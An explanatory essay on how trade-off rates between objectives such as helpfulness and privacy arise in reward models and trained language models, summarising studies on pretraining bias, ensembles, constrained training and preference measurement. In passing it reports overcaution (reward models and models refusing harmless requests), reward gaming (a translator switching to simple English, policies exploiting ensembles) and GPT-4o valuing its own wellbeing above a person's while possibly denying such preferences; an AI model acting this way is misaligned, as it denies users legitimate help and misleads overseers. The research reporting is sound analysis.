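If reward models built from copies of one language model differ, those built from different language models might differ systematically. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two families of open models.

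The method is to ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score possible one-word answers. The full version scores every token (a word or a piece of one) in the model's vocabulary, which gives a complete ranking without sampling answers. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variations of "Freedom".

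To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had validated. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals), with words such as "success" and "ability". Another covers communion (relationships with others), with words such as "family" and "friendship". They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked for the best thing in half of the versions and the worst thing in the other half.

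When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. They also affected the top of the ranking, which matters most when a developer trains a language model to maximise the score:

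| Average number in the top ten tokens | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency | 0 | 2.33 |

The two groups also ranked words from a dictionary of moral values differently. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. The reversed questions gave less clear results here, and only care showed the expected reversal.

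### Tracing the difference to pretraining

These ten models came from several developers, so something other than the base model might explain the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models themselves. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to agency and communion words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

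They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model has a known solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. Running this backwards gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt:

reward of an answer = log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

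This log ratio can be large even for nonsense tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. For example, if Llama gives a token a probability of 30% and Gemma gives it 10%, the log ratio is 1.10 and the weighted score is 0.22. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of almost zero.

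To check the measure, researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure recovered all ten. When they then compared Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to increase with model size.

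### How much data it takes

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and using the same data and settings for both. In one run, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps. Llama's reward model came to score words like "families" more highly, and Gemma's did the same for words like "choice". After about a third of the training, the rankings stabilised, but a gap remained.

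To see whether more data would close the gap between Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained further pairs of models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another data set. The source of the data made little difference, but reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

Even that was not enough for every base model. In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned even more toward communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and may have widened, and a gap remained after training on 106,000. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, but Christian and colleagues did not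 test this separately.

This is good evidence that the starting point can still influence a reward model after a normal amount of training. It is weaker evidence about trade-off rates, because the experiments rank single words, and a model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" could still have almost any rate between hours and records. The 100,000 comparisons come from general-purpose data, most of which probably has little to do with freedom or love, so that figure isn't a target for an auditor either. A few dozen offers between 3 and 10 hours might do more to determine k than another 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, for the same reason that ten thousand refusals of 2-hour offers would do nothing.

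### Ten scores from one network

Training many full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often look for a way to measure disagreement that takes less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten identically configured reward models that give widely varying scores to the same answer. On four groups of test questions, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant.

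However, the ten models differed only in their final layers. The researchers trained one reward model based on Gemma 2B and added nine more final layers, each of which computes its own score. They then froze the rest of the network and trained only these layers, for half a pass through about 50,000 comparisons. All ten layers received the same inputs from the same examples, so their disagreement probably comes mostly from different starting weights and brief training. Fitting a final layer to fixed inputs is a logistic regression. With even a slight penalty on large weights, it has a single best solution, which all ten layers would reach if training continued long enough.

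An auditor who wants to know how much training luck affects the trade-off rate k has to compute k for each model and compare the values. The variance in score gaps doesn't measure this, because doubling both weights doubles every gap but leaves k unchanged.

### Combining models also picks a rate

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the others will offset one model's error. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Each reward model can add an arbitrary constant to its scores for all the answers to a prompt. If these constants differ between models, the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest constant. They therefore added a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

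The method for combining scores is another selection rule. Suppose three office models have a = 0.5 and rates of 4, 6 and 8, and all score doing nothing at zero. The mean and the median of their scores both give a rate of 6. The minimum gives a rate of 8, because an offer's lowest score is above zero only if all three models score it above zero. A developer who switches from the mean to the minimum to guard against errors also raises the value of a record by two hours.

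Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust than single models, and that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But ensembles could not correct errors that all their members shared, and language models trained against them still learned to exploit these. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality.

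### Retrain and report the spread

An auditor can use these results to find out how much of a model's rate comes from the selection rule:

1. Work out the admissible range from the raters' choices.
2. Retrain the reward model with several fine-tuning seeds, changing nothing else.
3. Repeat this with at least one base model from another family. Few auditors can afford to repeat the pretraining with new seeds, but they can often start from a different published model.
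4. Vary the settings that act as a prior, such as the strength of the penalty and the number of steps. For a Bayesian fit, vary the prior itself.
5. Change the units. For a network that reads text, this means describing the same offer as "6 hours" and "360 minutes".
6. Find each model's rate for the same starting outcome and step size, and report all the rates, grouped by what changed.

Suppose the retraining gives these rates, in hours per record:

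| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Base model B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

Changing the seed moves the rate by up to half an hour, while changing the base model moves it by about two hours. A developer who tested only seeds on base model A would have reported a rate close to 5 and concluded that training was stable. The auditor should also avoid reporting only the overall average of 5.9, which implies that the assistant should accept the 6-hour offer, although all three models from base B refuse it.

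All six rates lie within the admissible range of 3 to 10, so each model fits the rater's answers. The most useful new questions are therefore offers between about 5 and 7 hours. If one of the rates were 2, the auditor should suspect that training stopped too early or that the penalty was too strong.

### What a narrow spread can miss

If all six rates had instead been close to 5, the rater's answers would still allow any rate from 3 to 10, so the agreement would have to come from something else the runs share. That might be a mistaken assumption, such as that the tenth hour is worth as much as the first, or a misleading pattern in the training data.

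In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found evidence that shared patterns of this kind are a real problem. They studied four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same comparisons. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, technical jargon or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people then judged each pair of answers. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, and the models favoured the exaggerated versions much more often than people did.

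The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The raters may have liked these answers for other reasons, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon or the list itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show that using two base models does not by itself remove this kind of bias. The results are averages over the four models, so they don't show how closely the models agreed.

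In the office, the answers that save the most time might also be the best written. Every retrained model could then attribute some of the value of good writing to the hours saved. All six models might end up with rates near 4 that differ by only a few minutes, even if the rater's own rate is 7. Retraining on the same data can't reveal this, whatever the seed or base model. To test for it, the auditor can change the hours saved in some answers while keeping the writing equally good, and ask the rater to compare them again.

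The spread is also not a probability distribution for the true rate. If five of six models had rates below 6, that would not make it 83% likely that the rater's rate is below 6, because the auditor chose which seeds and base models to try. And if the rater has a preferential gap from 5 to 8 hours, there is no single true rate. The spread would then show only which rates training happens to produce within the gap, and it could be much narrower than the gap.

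## Set the rate between separate objectives

When one reward model covers both hours and records, its trade-off rate often depends on settings that nobody chose with privacy in mind. A developer can take more control by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, then choosing how to combine their scores. This choice sets the rate, even if the developer only adds the scores or gives them "equal" weights.

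### Why developers separate helpfulness and harm

*Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of chat models from Meta, gives the usual reason for training separate reward models. Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so a single reward model may struggle to do well on both. Meta collected comparisons for each objective and trained a reward model for each. When raters found one answer significantly better, the safety model agreed with them on 94% of the safety pairs but only 65% of the helpfulness pairs.

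Raters also seem to find separate questions easier. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

But answers to separate questions don't show how the rater weighs one objective against the other. The office rater would label the plan that saves 6 hours and exposes one record as more helpful, and doing nothing as less harmful. They would give the same two answers whether the plan saved 1 hour or 100. If the developer collects only these labels, the admissible range for k runs from zero to infinity, however many there are. The rater's refusal at 3 hours and acceptance at 10 narrowed the range because they were overall choices.

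### Two scores with no common unit

Suppose the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to each set of labels. A unit of each score then measures how reliably raters agree on one question, so the units don't show how much help makes up for a given amount of harm. If raters became better at judging harm, the harm scores would spread out even though the answers were no more harmful.

The developer might combine the scores as

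total = w × helpfulness − v × harm

It then takes v/w points of helpfulness to make up for one point of harm. Subtracting the harm score from the helpfulness score makes this rate 1. A common alternative is to standardise first, dividing each score by its standard deviation. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and harm scores 0.5, one raw point of helpfulness adds 0.5 to the total and one raw point of harm subtracts 2, so the rate is 4. If a new mix of prompts lowers the standard deviation of the harm scores to 0.1, the rate becomes 20.

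To convert this into hours per record, suppose each hour saved adds 0.5 to the helpfulness score and each exposed record adds 0.75 to the harm score:

| Combination with "equal" weights | Standard deviation of harm | Helpfulness points per point of harm | Rate k (hours per record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Irrelevant | 1 | 1.5 |
| Standardised, original prompts | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Standardised, mostly harmless prompts | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
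| Standardised, riskier prompts | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

With k = 1.5, the assistant would accept the 3-hour offer that the rater refused, and with k = 30 it would refuse the 10-hour offer that the rater accepted. Standardising also lowers the penalty for each exposure when the prompts become riskier, which is probably the opposite of what the developer wants. Computing the standard deviations once, on a fixed set of prompts, keeps the rate from drifting. The developer can also choose a rate first and calculate v/w from it. For k = 6, a record's 0.75 points of harm must offset 3 points of helpfulness, so v/w must be 4.

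An overall benchmark score involves the same kind of choice. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks reward models by averaging two tests of helpfulness and two of harmlessness. GPT-4o came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth, although Claude did best on helpfulness. If helpfulness counted for more than about 71% of the total instead of half, Claude would overtake GPT-4o.

### Normalising within each prompt

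Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which itself normalises rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. *DVAO* (2026) describes two common ways to handle several rewards: add them and normalise the total, or normalise each one and add the results.

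*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding rewards before normalizing them lets the reward with the larger spread dominate. It proves that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. If the standard deviations are 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.24.

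They tested this by training models to translate English into accurate and readable Japanese. When they added the two rewards before normalising them, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model rewrote the sentence in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when they normalised each reward before adding. *Decomposer* (2026), about a model that turns symbolic music into programs, normalises rewards separately for the same reason.

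Normalising each reward first removes the dependence on units, but it makes the rate depend on the other answers in the group. With equal weights, if the two rewards are hours saved and records kept private,

k = standard deviation of hours in the group / standard deviation of records in the group

Suppose a group has two answers. The first saves 6 hours but exposes one record, and the second does nothing. The normalised values for hours are +0.71 and −0.71, and those for privacy are −0.71 and +0.71. Each answer's two values add up to zero, so both answers have an advantage of zero. The same would happen if the first answer saved 1 hour or 100.

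In larger groups, the rate can differ from task to task. If it is 3 in one task and 9 in another, training favours giving up one record to gain 4 hours in the first and refusing to give one up for 8 hours in the second. A consistency test detects this wasteful combination. Adding the rewards before dividing avoids it, because dividing the total by any positive number leaves its rate unchanged.

### Weights that do less than they seem to

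Developers often set the numbers by hand. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) scores an unsafe answer at −1, a safe one at +1.25 and a safe and friendly one at +2.5. A safe answer gains 1.25 points if it becomes friendly and loses 2.25 if it becomes unsafe, so making nine safe answers friendly offsets making five others unsafe.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead compares several sets of weights for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. It uses equal weights (1:1:1) because they gave the best safety compliance on two benchmarks, while heavily skewed weights made training unstable. These results are a reason to prefer equal weights for safety, but they don't establish how much usefulness a given improvement in safety is worth.

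Changing a weight may also have little effect on behaviour. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed it. Liu and colleagues explain that when one reward is much easier to earn than the other, the model tends to maximise the easier one regardless of the weights.

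They had more success with a conditional reward, which gives credit for meeting the length limit only if the answer is correct. With their preferred normalisation method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects under the conditional reward.

A conditional reward suits objectives with a strict order of priority. In the office, it would give credit for hours only if the plan exposed no records. No number of hours could then make up for an exposure, which contradicts the rater's acceptance of the 10-hour offer.

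### Rewarding answers that are good on both counts

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object that a sum of raw scores lets strength in one property offset weakness in another. They define an answer as "good" on a property if raters would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and maximise the probability that it is good on every property:

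log σ(helpfulness − reference) + log σ(harmlessness − reference)

Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one:

| Answer | Beats the helpfulness reference | Beats the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The last column multiplies the two percentages, which assumes that raters' judgments of the two properties are independent for a given answer. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed sum did substantially better than the raw sum when a separate model judged answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

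This method still has a trade-off rate, which varies from answer to answer. Adding a point to a score helps in proportion to 1 minus the chance of beating the reference. One point of harmlessness makes up for one point of helpfulness in the balanced answer, but only about 0.02 points (0.01/0.55) in the lopsided one.

The rate also depends on the reference chosen for each objective, which sets what counts as "good enough". Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 15% of the original model's answers would exceed. If a stricter helpfulness reference cut the balanced answer's chance of beating it to 50%, one point of harmlessness would make up for 0.2 points of helpfulness instead of 1.

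### A cap in place of a weight

A company may find it easier to say how many exposures it will tolerate than how many hours each exposure is worth. It can then cap exposures and have the assistant save as many hours as possible within that cap. The cap implies a rate between hours and exposures, and that rate depends on what the assistant can do.

Suppose an assistant that exposes p records per 1,000 tasks can save at most 100√p hours. Each additional exposure saves less time than the one before. The slope is 50/√p, so the last exposure saves about 10 hours when p is 25 and about 5 when p is 100. A cap of 25 therefore implies a rate of 10 hours per record, and a cap of 100 implies a rate of 5.

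Now suppose a better system can save 200√p hours:

| Policy | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 25 records | 25 exposed, 500 hours saved, k = 10 | 25 exposed, 1,000 hours saved, k = 20 |
| Cap of 100 records | 100 exposed, 1,000 hours saved, k = 5 | 100 exposed, 2,000 hours saved, k = 10 |
| Fixed rate of 10 hours per record | 25 exposed, 500 hours saved | 100 exposed, 2,000 hours saved |

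With the cap of 25, exposures stay the same, but the improved system rejects trades of up to 20 hours for one record, even though the rater accepts 10. With the fixed rate, the assistant still accepts the same trades, but more of them are now worthwhile, so exposures quadruple. Someone who set the rate based on the original system might not have expected this increase.

Caps from 25 to about 278 records imply a rate within the rater's range of 3 to 10 hours for the original system, and caps from 100 to about 1,111 records do so for the improved system. A cap between 100 and 278 records would therefore agree with the rater's answers both before and after the upgrade.

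A cap has no effect until the assistant reaches it. If the cap is 100 records but the assistant has only 60 opportunities to expose one, the implied rate is zero, and the assistant could expose a record to save a minute. A developer can prevent this by combining the cap with a minimum rate, such as the 3 hours per record that the rater refused.

### The Lagrange multiplier

To train under a cap, a developer can turn it into a penalty and adjust the size of the penalty automatically. In the office, the assistant maximises

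hours saved − λ × (records exposed − cap)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. The assistant keeps exposing records until the next one would save fewer than λ hours, so λ is the trade-off rate k. Training raises λ while exposures are above the cap and lowers it while they are below.

Suppose the original system has a cap of 25 exposed records, and each update adds 0.04 × (records − 25) to λ. At λ = 5, the assistant exposes 100 records, 75 over the cap, so λ rises to 8. It then exposes 39, and λ rises to about 8.6. Eventually λ settles at 10, where the assistant exposes exactly 25.

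Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2023. Their crowdworkers compared answers and also labelled each one as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They also used the safety labels to train the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, whereas in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the zero point is arbitrary.

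Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee, they required only that

average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the developer sets. Averaging weakens the guarantee. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of +9, even though the last is clearly unsafe.

The researchers compared this adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still rated the adaptive version's answers higher. After three rounds of training, human labellers found 2.45% of answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. The multiplier explains only part of this drop, because each round also used new data and the later rounds added prompts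 designed to provoke harmful answers.

A fixed weight might have matched the adaptive multiplier, since the comparison tried only seven widely spaced weights and could easily have missed the best one. In the office, a fixed rate of 10 and a cap of 25 lead the original system to the same behaviour. Finding the best weight automatically is a practical advantage, but the developer still has to choose d, which determines where λ ends up. An auditor should record the final λ and check the implied rate whenever the system or the prompts change.

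### When one reward model learns both

Going back to a single reward model doesn't remove the conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on comparisons for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. When at least one of the two specialised models got an item right, the mixed model also got it right an average of 57% of the time on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero.

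This is a demanding standard, because a model that almost always favours refusal gets nearly every "should refuse" item right. Results on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, show the difficulty:

| Training labels | Accuracy when refusal is right | Accuracy when answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
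| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The mixed models scored lower than the better specialist in each column but much higher overall. Their lower scores on individual tasks partly reflect a compromise that a developer might want.

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active on each kind of data and found that the helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of them, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the others had little effect. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialised models tended to shift accuracy in opposite directions, while on helpfulness tasks the effect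 was close to zero. All the models were small, so larger ones may have more capacity to keep the two objectives separate.

In a mixed model, the proportions of the data act as weights. *Llama 2* lists about 122,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in the same public collection, so 74% of the labels concern helpfulness. If 74% of the office's labels likewise favoured acceptance whatever the offer, the model could learn to accept any offer. The same can happen when labels from raters who disagree are pooled.

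### Written instructions with two values and no rate

Developers also guide models with written specifications, which list principles to follow. "Save staff time" and "protect private records" are both sensible, but they don't settle whether to expose one record to save 6 hours. An assistant could expose the record or refuse, and cite one of the principles either way.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured each value. The twelve models diverged substantially in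 more than 70,000 scenarios.

The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three models from different companies as judges. They were most interested in scenarios where all five models failed, because varied responses should usually include at least one that complies:

| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
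| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The percentage in the last column rises almost fivefold from the first row to the third. When the researchers grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, it rose more than 13-fold, from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest. Their summary therefore gives a range of 5 to 13 times.

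In some of the cases examined, principles directly contradicted each other. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and avoid giving out dangerous information. If a request could be legitimate research, refusing breaks the first principle and answering may break the second. In other cases, all the models complied with the specification, but some were much more helpful. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives.

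These failure rates depend on the judges, who often disagreed about what the specification requires. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. The three agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Failing" also includes responses that judges called ambiguous. Because the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict, the percentages don't estimate how often models break the specification in ordinary use.

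### The case for judgement

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use such results to add clearer definitions, more examples and explicit guidance for difficult cases. This will help with some conflicts, but there are good reasons to leave others to the model's judgement. A list of 3,307 values contains almost 5.5 million pairs, so nobody could write down a rate for each. Even one pair may need many rates, since an exposed medical file matters more than an exposed lunch order. If the people a developer consults have a preferential gap, writing a precise rate into the specification would misrepresent them as agreeing on one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some ethical trade-offs may have no truly neutral answer.

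The main objection is that judgement also produces a rate, which depends on who trained the model. Across the scenarios, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency. A company that switched suppliers could therefore get a different answer about the 6-hour offer without changing its instructions. Models can also judge poorly. Some of the larger ones refused a harmless programming request because it involved a Rust feature called "unsafe".

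A specification can limit this problem by stating the cases people have already decided. In the office, it could require the assistant to refuse 3 hours for one record and accept 10, and list what matters in between, such as how sensitive the record is and how urgent the work is. An auditor could then count a wrong answer at 3 or 10 hours as a violation, and treat disagreement at 6 hours as discretion the developer chose to allow.

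## Measure the rates a trained model uses

Choosing training settings or weights with a trade-off rate in mind only helps if the auditor can measure the rate that results. With a reward model, the auditor can measure the rate by matching scores. A language model gives no score for an outcome, so the auditor has to ask it questions. The measured rate can depend heavily on how they ask.

### Matching scores in a reward model

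Suppose a prompt requests a plan for an office task, and the auditor writes several answers that differ only in their numbers. The starting plan saves 2 hours, exposes no records and scores 1.4. The auditor then tries plans that expose one record:

| Hours saved, with one record exposed | Score | Compared with 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 | Below |
| 12 | 2.6 | Above |
| 7 | 1.1 | Below |
| 9.5 | 1.9 | Above |
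| 8.25 | 1.5 | Above |
| 7.6 | 1.3 | Below |

A straight line between the last two scores reaches 1.4 at about 7.9 hours, so it takes 5.9 extra hours to make up for the record. Halving works better here than with human raters, because a reward model gives the same text nearly the same score every time.

The answers should all respond to the same prompt, because the constant in a reward model's scores can differ between prompts. They should also be worded alike. If the starting plan doesn't mention records, it is shorter than the others, and length often affects a reward model's scores. Writing "0 private records exposed" avoids this. The auditor should also score a wide range of hours, because a model that takes text as input might give 10 hours a lower score than 9, and the score could then cross 1.4 more than once.

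The next step is to repeat the search with other prompts, wordings and quantities. The results might look like this:

| Wording | Starting from 2 hours saved | Starting from 20 hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| "One private record exposed" | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| "A client's file left open" | 9.1 | 12.7 |

The columns may reasonably differ, since later hours can be worth less than earlier ones, but a difference between the rows is a fault if both phrases describe the same event.

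The geometric mean is a safer summary of several rates than the arithmetic mean, which depends on whether the rates are in hours per record or records per hour. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 hours per record is 6 hours per record, and converting both rates to records per hour first gives the equivalent 1/6.

For some prompts, the score may never return to its old value, even at 1,000 hours. Suppose this happens for 5 of 20 prompts, and the other 15 give rates near 6. The auditor should report those 5 separately, because an average of the other 15 would hide that no tested number of hours restored the score in a quarter of the cases.

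### Asking a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against conflating a reward model's scores with the answers of an assistant trained toward them. Training usually limits how far the assistant can move from the original language model, which may have had its own leanings. A reward model with a rate of 6 hours per record could therefore produce an assistant that answers as if its rate were 4 or 9, so an auditor who needs both rates has to measure both systems.

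The usual method is a forced choice between options labelled A and B. With some models, the auditor can also see the logits, which are the raw scores the model computes for every token it could write next. The chance of each token is proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule is a kind of choice model economists use, with the logits as utilities. With an open model, the auditor can therefore read the utilities directly instead of inferring them from choices, as economists have to do with people.

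Suppose the assistant can accept 6.5 hours for one record or do nothing, and the temperature is 1. When the offer is option A, the logit for "A" is 1.5 higher than for "B", so the assistant answers "A" 82% of the time. When the offer is option B, the logit for "A" is still 0.9 higher, and the assistant answers "A" 71% of the time. If position simply adds a constant, the average of the two gaps, 1.2, is the bonus for being listed first, and half the difference between the gaps, 0.3, is the preference for the offer. The auditor can then lower the hours until that preference reaches zero.

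Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and responded smoothly to gradual changes. But moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster note that this instability is observable only near indifference. It should therefore matter little for most choices, but it interferes with measuring trade-off rates, because a rate is the point of indifference. If each hour adds 0.5 to the logit gap and an irrelevant third option shifts the gap by 0.5, the measured rate moves by one hour.

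### From forced choices to lives per life

The best-known attempt to measure such rates in language models is the one by Mazeika and colleagues, who call them exchange rates. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose several goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and describe each in several quantities.
2. Show the model two of these outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", and ask which implied state it would prefer. It must answer "A" or "B".
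3. Ask in both orders, usually ten times each, and average the answers. To save queries, choose later pairs whose estimated utilities are close and which have had few comparisons.
4. Fit Thurstone's model, with a separate mean utility and variance for each outcome.
5. For each good, fit a curve through the mean utilities, U = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Then find the quantities of two goods at which their curves have equal utility.

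For goods 1 and 2, the last step means solving

a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

When a curve fits badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05, the researchers leave that good out.

"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper adds that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright, so finding them requires analysing many of its choices together.

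There is good evidence that the choices behind these figures have some structure. In the largest of the 23 models tested, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them, relabelled the options or put long stretches of unrelated code before the questions. But these checks cover the utilities of whole outcomes, and a trade-off rate can change a lot even when those utilities barely change.

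### How a slight preference becomes 20 to 1

If two goods have curves with the same slope a, the solution simplifies to

exchange rate = exp(difference in b / a)

Suppose the curve for Japanese lives is 0.3 higher than the curve for American lives, and a = 0.1. The rate is then e³, or about 20 American lives for one Japanese life. But if every outcome has a variance of 1, the model chooses the Japanese lives only 58% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

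The rate is extreme because the model barely responds to numbers. Here are the results for the same preference between countries with different slopes:

| Slope a | Chooses Japan, equal numbers | Chooses 10 lives over 1, same country | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 56% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 69% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 58% | 95% | 1.35 |

In the first row, the model chooses to save ten people over one only 56% of the time. This is a serious fault, but a different one from valuing one nationality 20 times as highly as another. An auditor needs the slope and the choice frequencies, as well as the rate, to tell the two faults apart. The variances also matter, because if each outcome had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the model in the first row would choose Japan 98% of the time, but the rate would still be 20.

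A flat slope also magnifies errors. If the difference in b could be off by 0.1 either way, a rate of 20 could be anything from 7 to 55. The utilities in these experiments range from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.1 in one good would hardly affect their correlation. A model's utilities can therefore pass every robustness check while its exchange rates change severalfold.

### Quantities and the zero point

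When the slopes differ, no single rate describes the model. Suppose an assistant's answers give these curves:

Hours saved: U = 0.5 ln N

Records kept private: U = 0.4 ln N + 0.9

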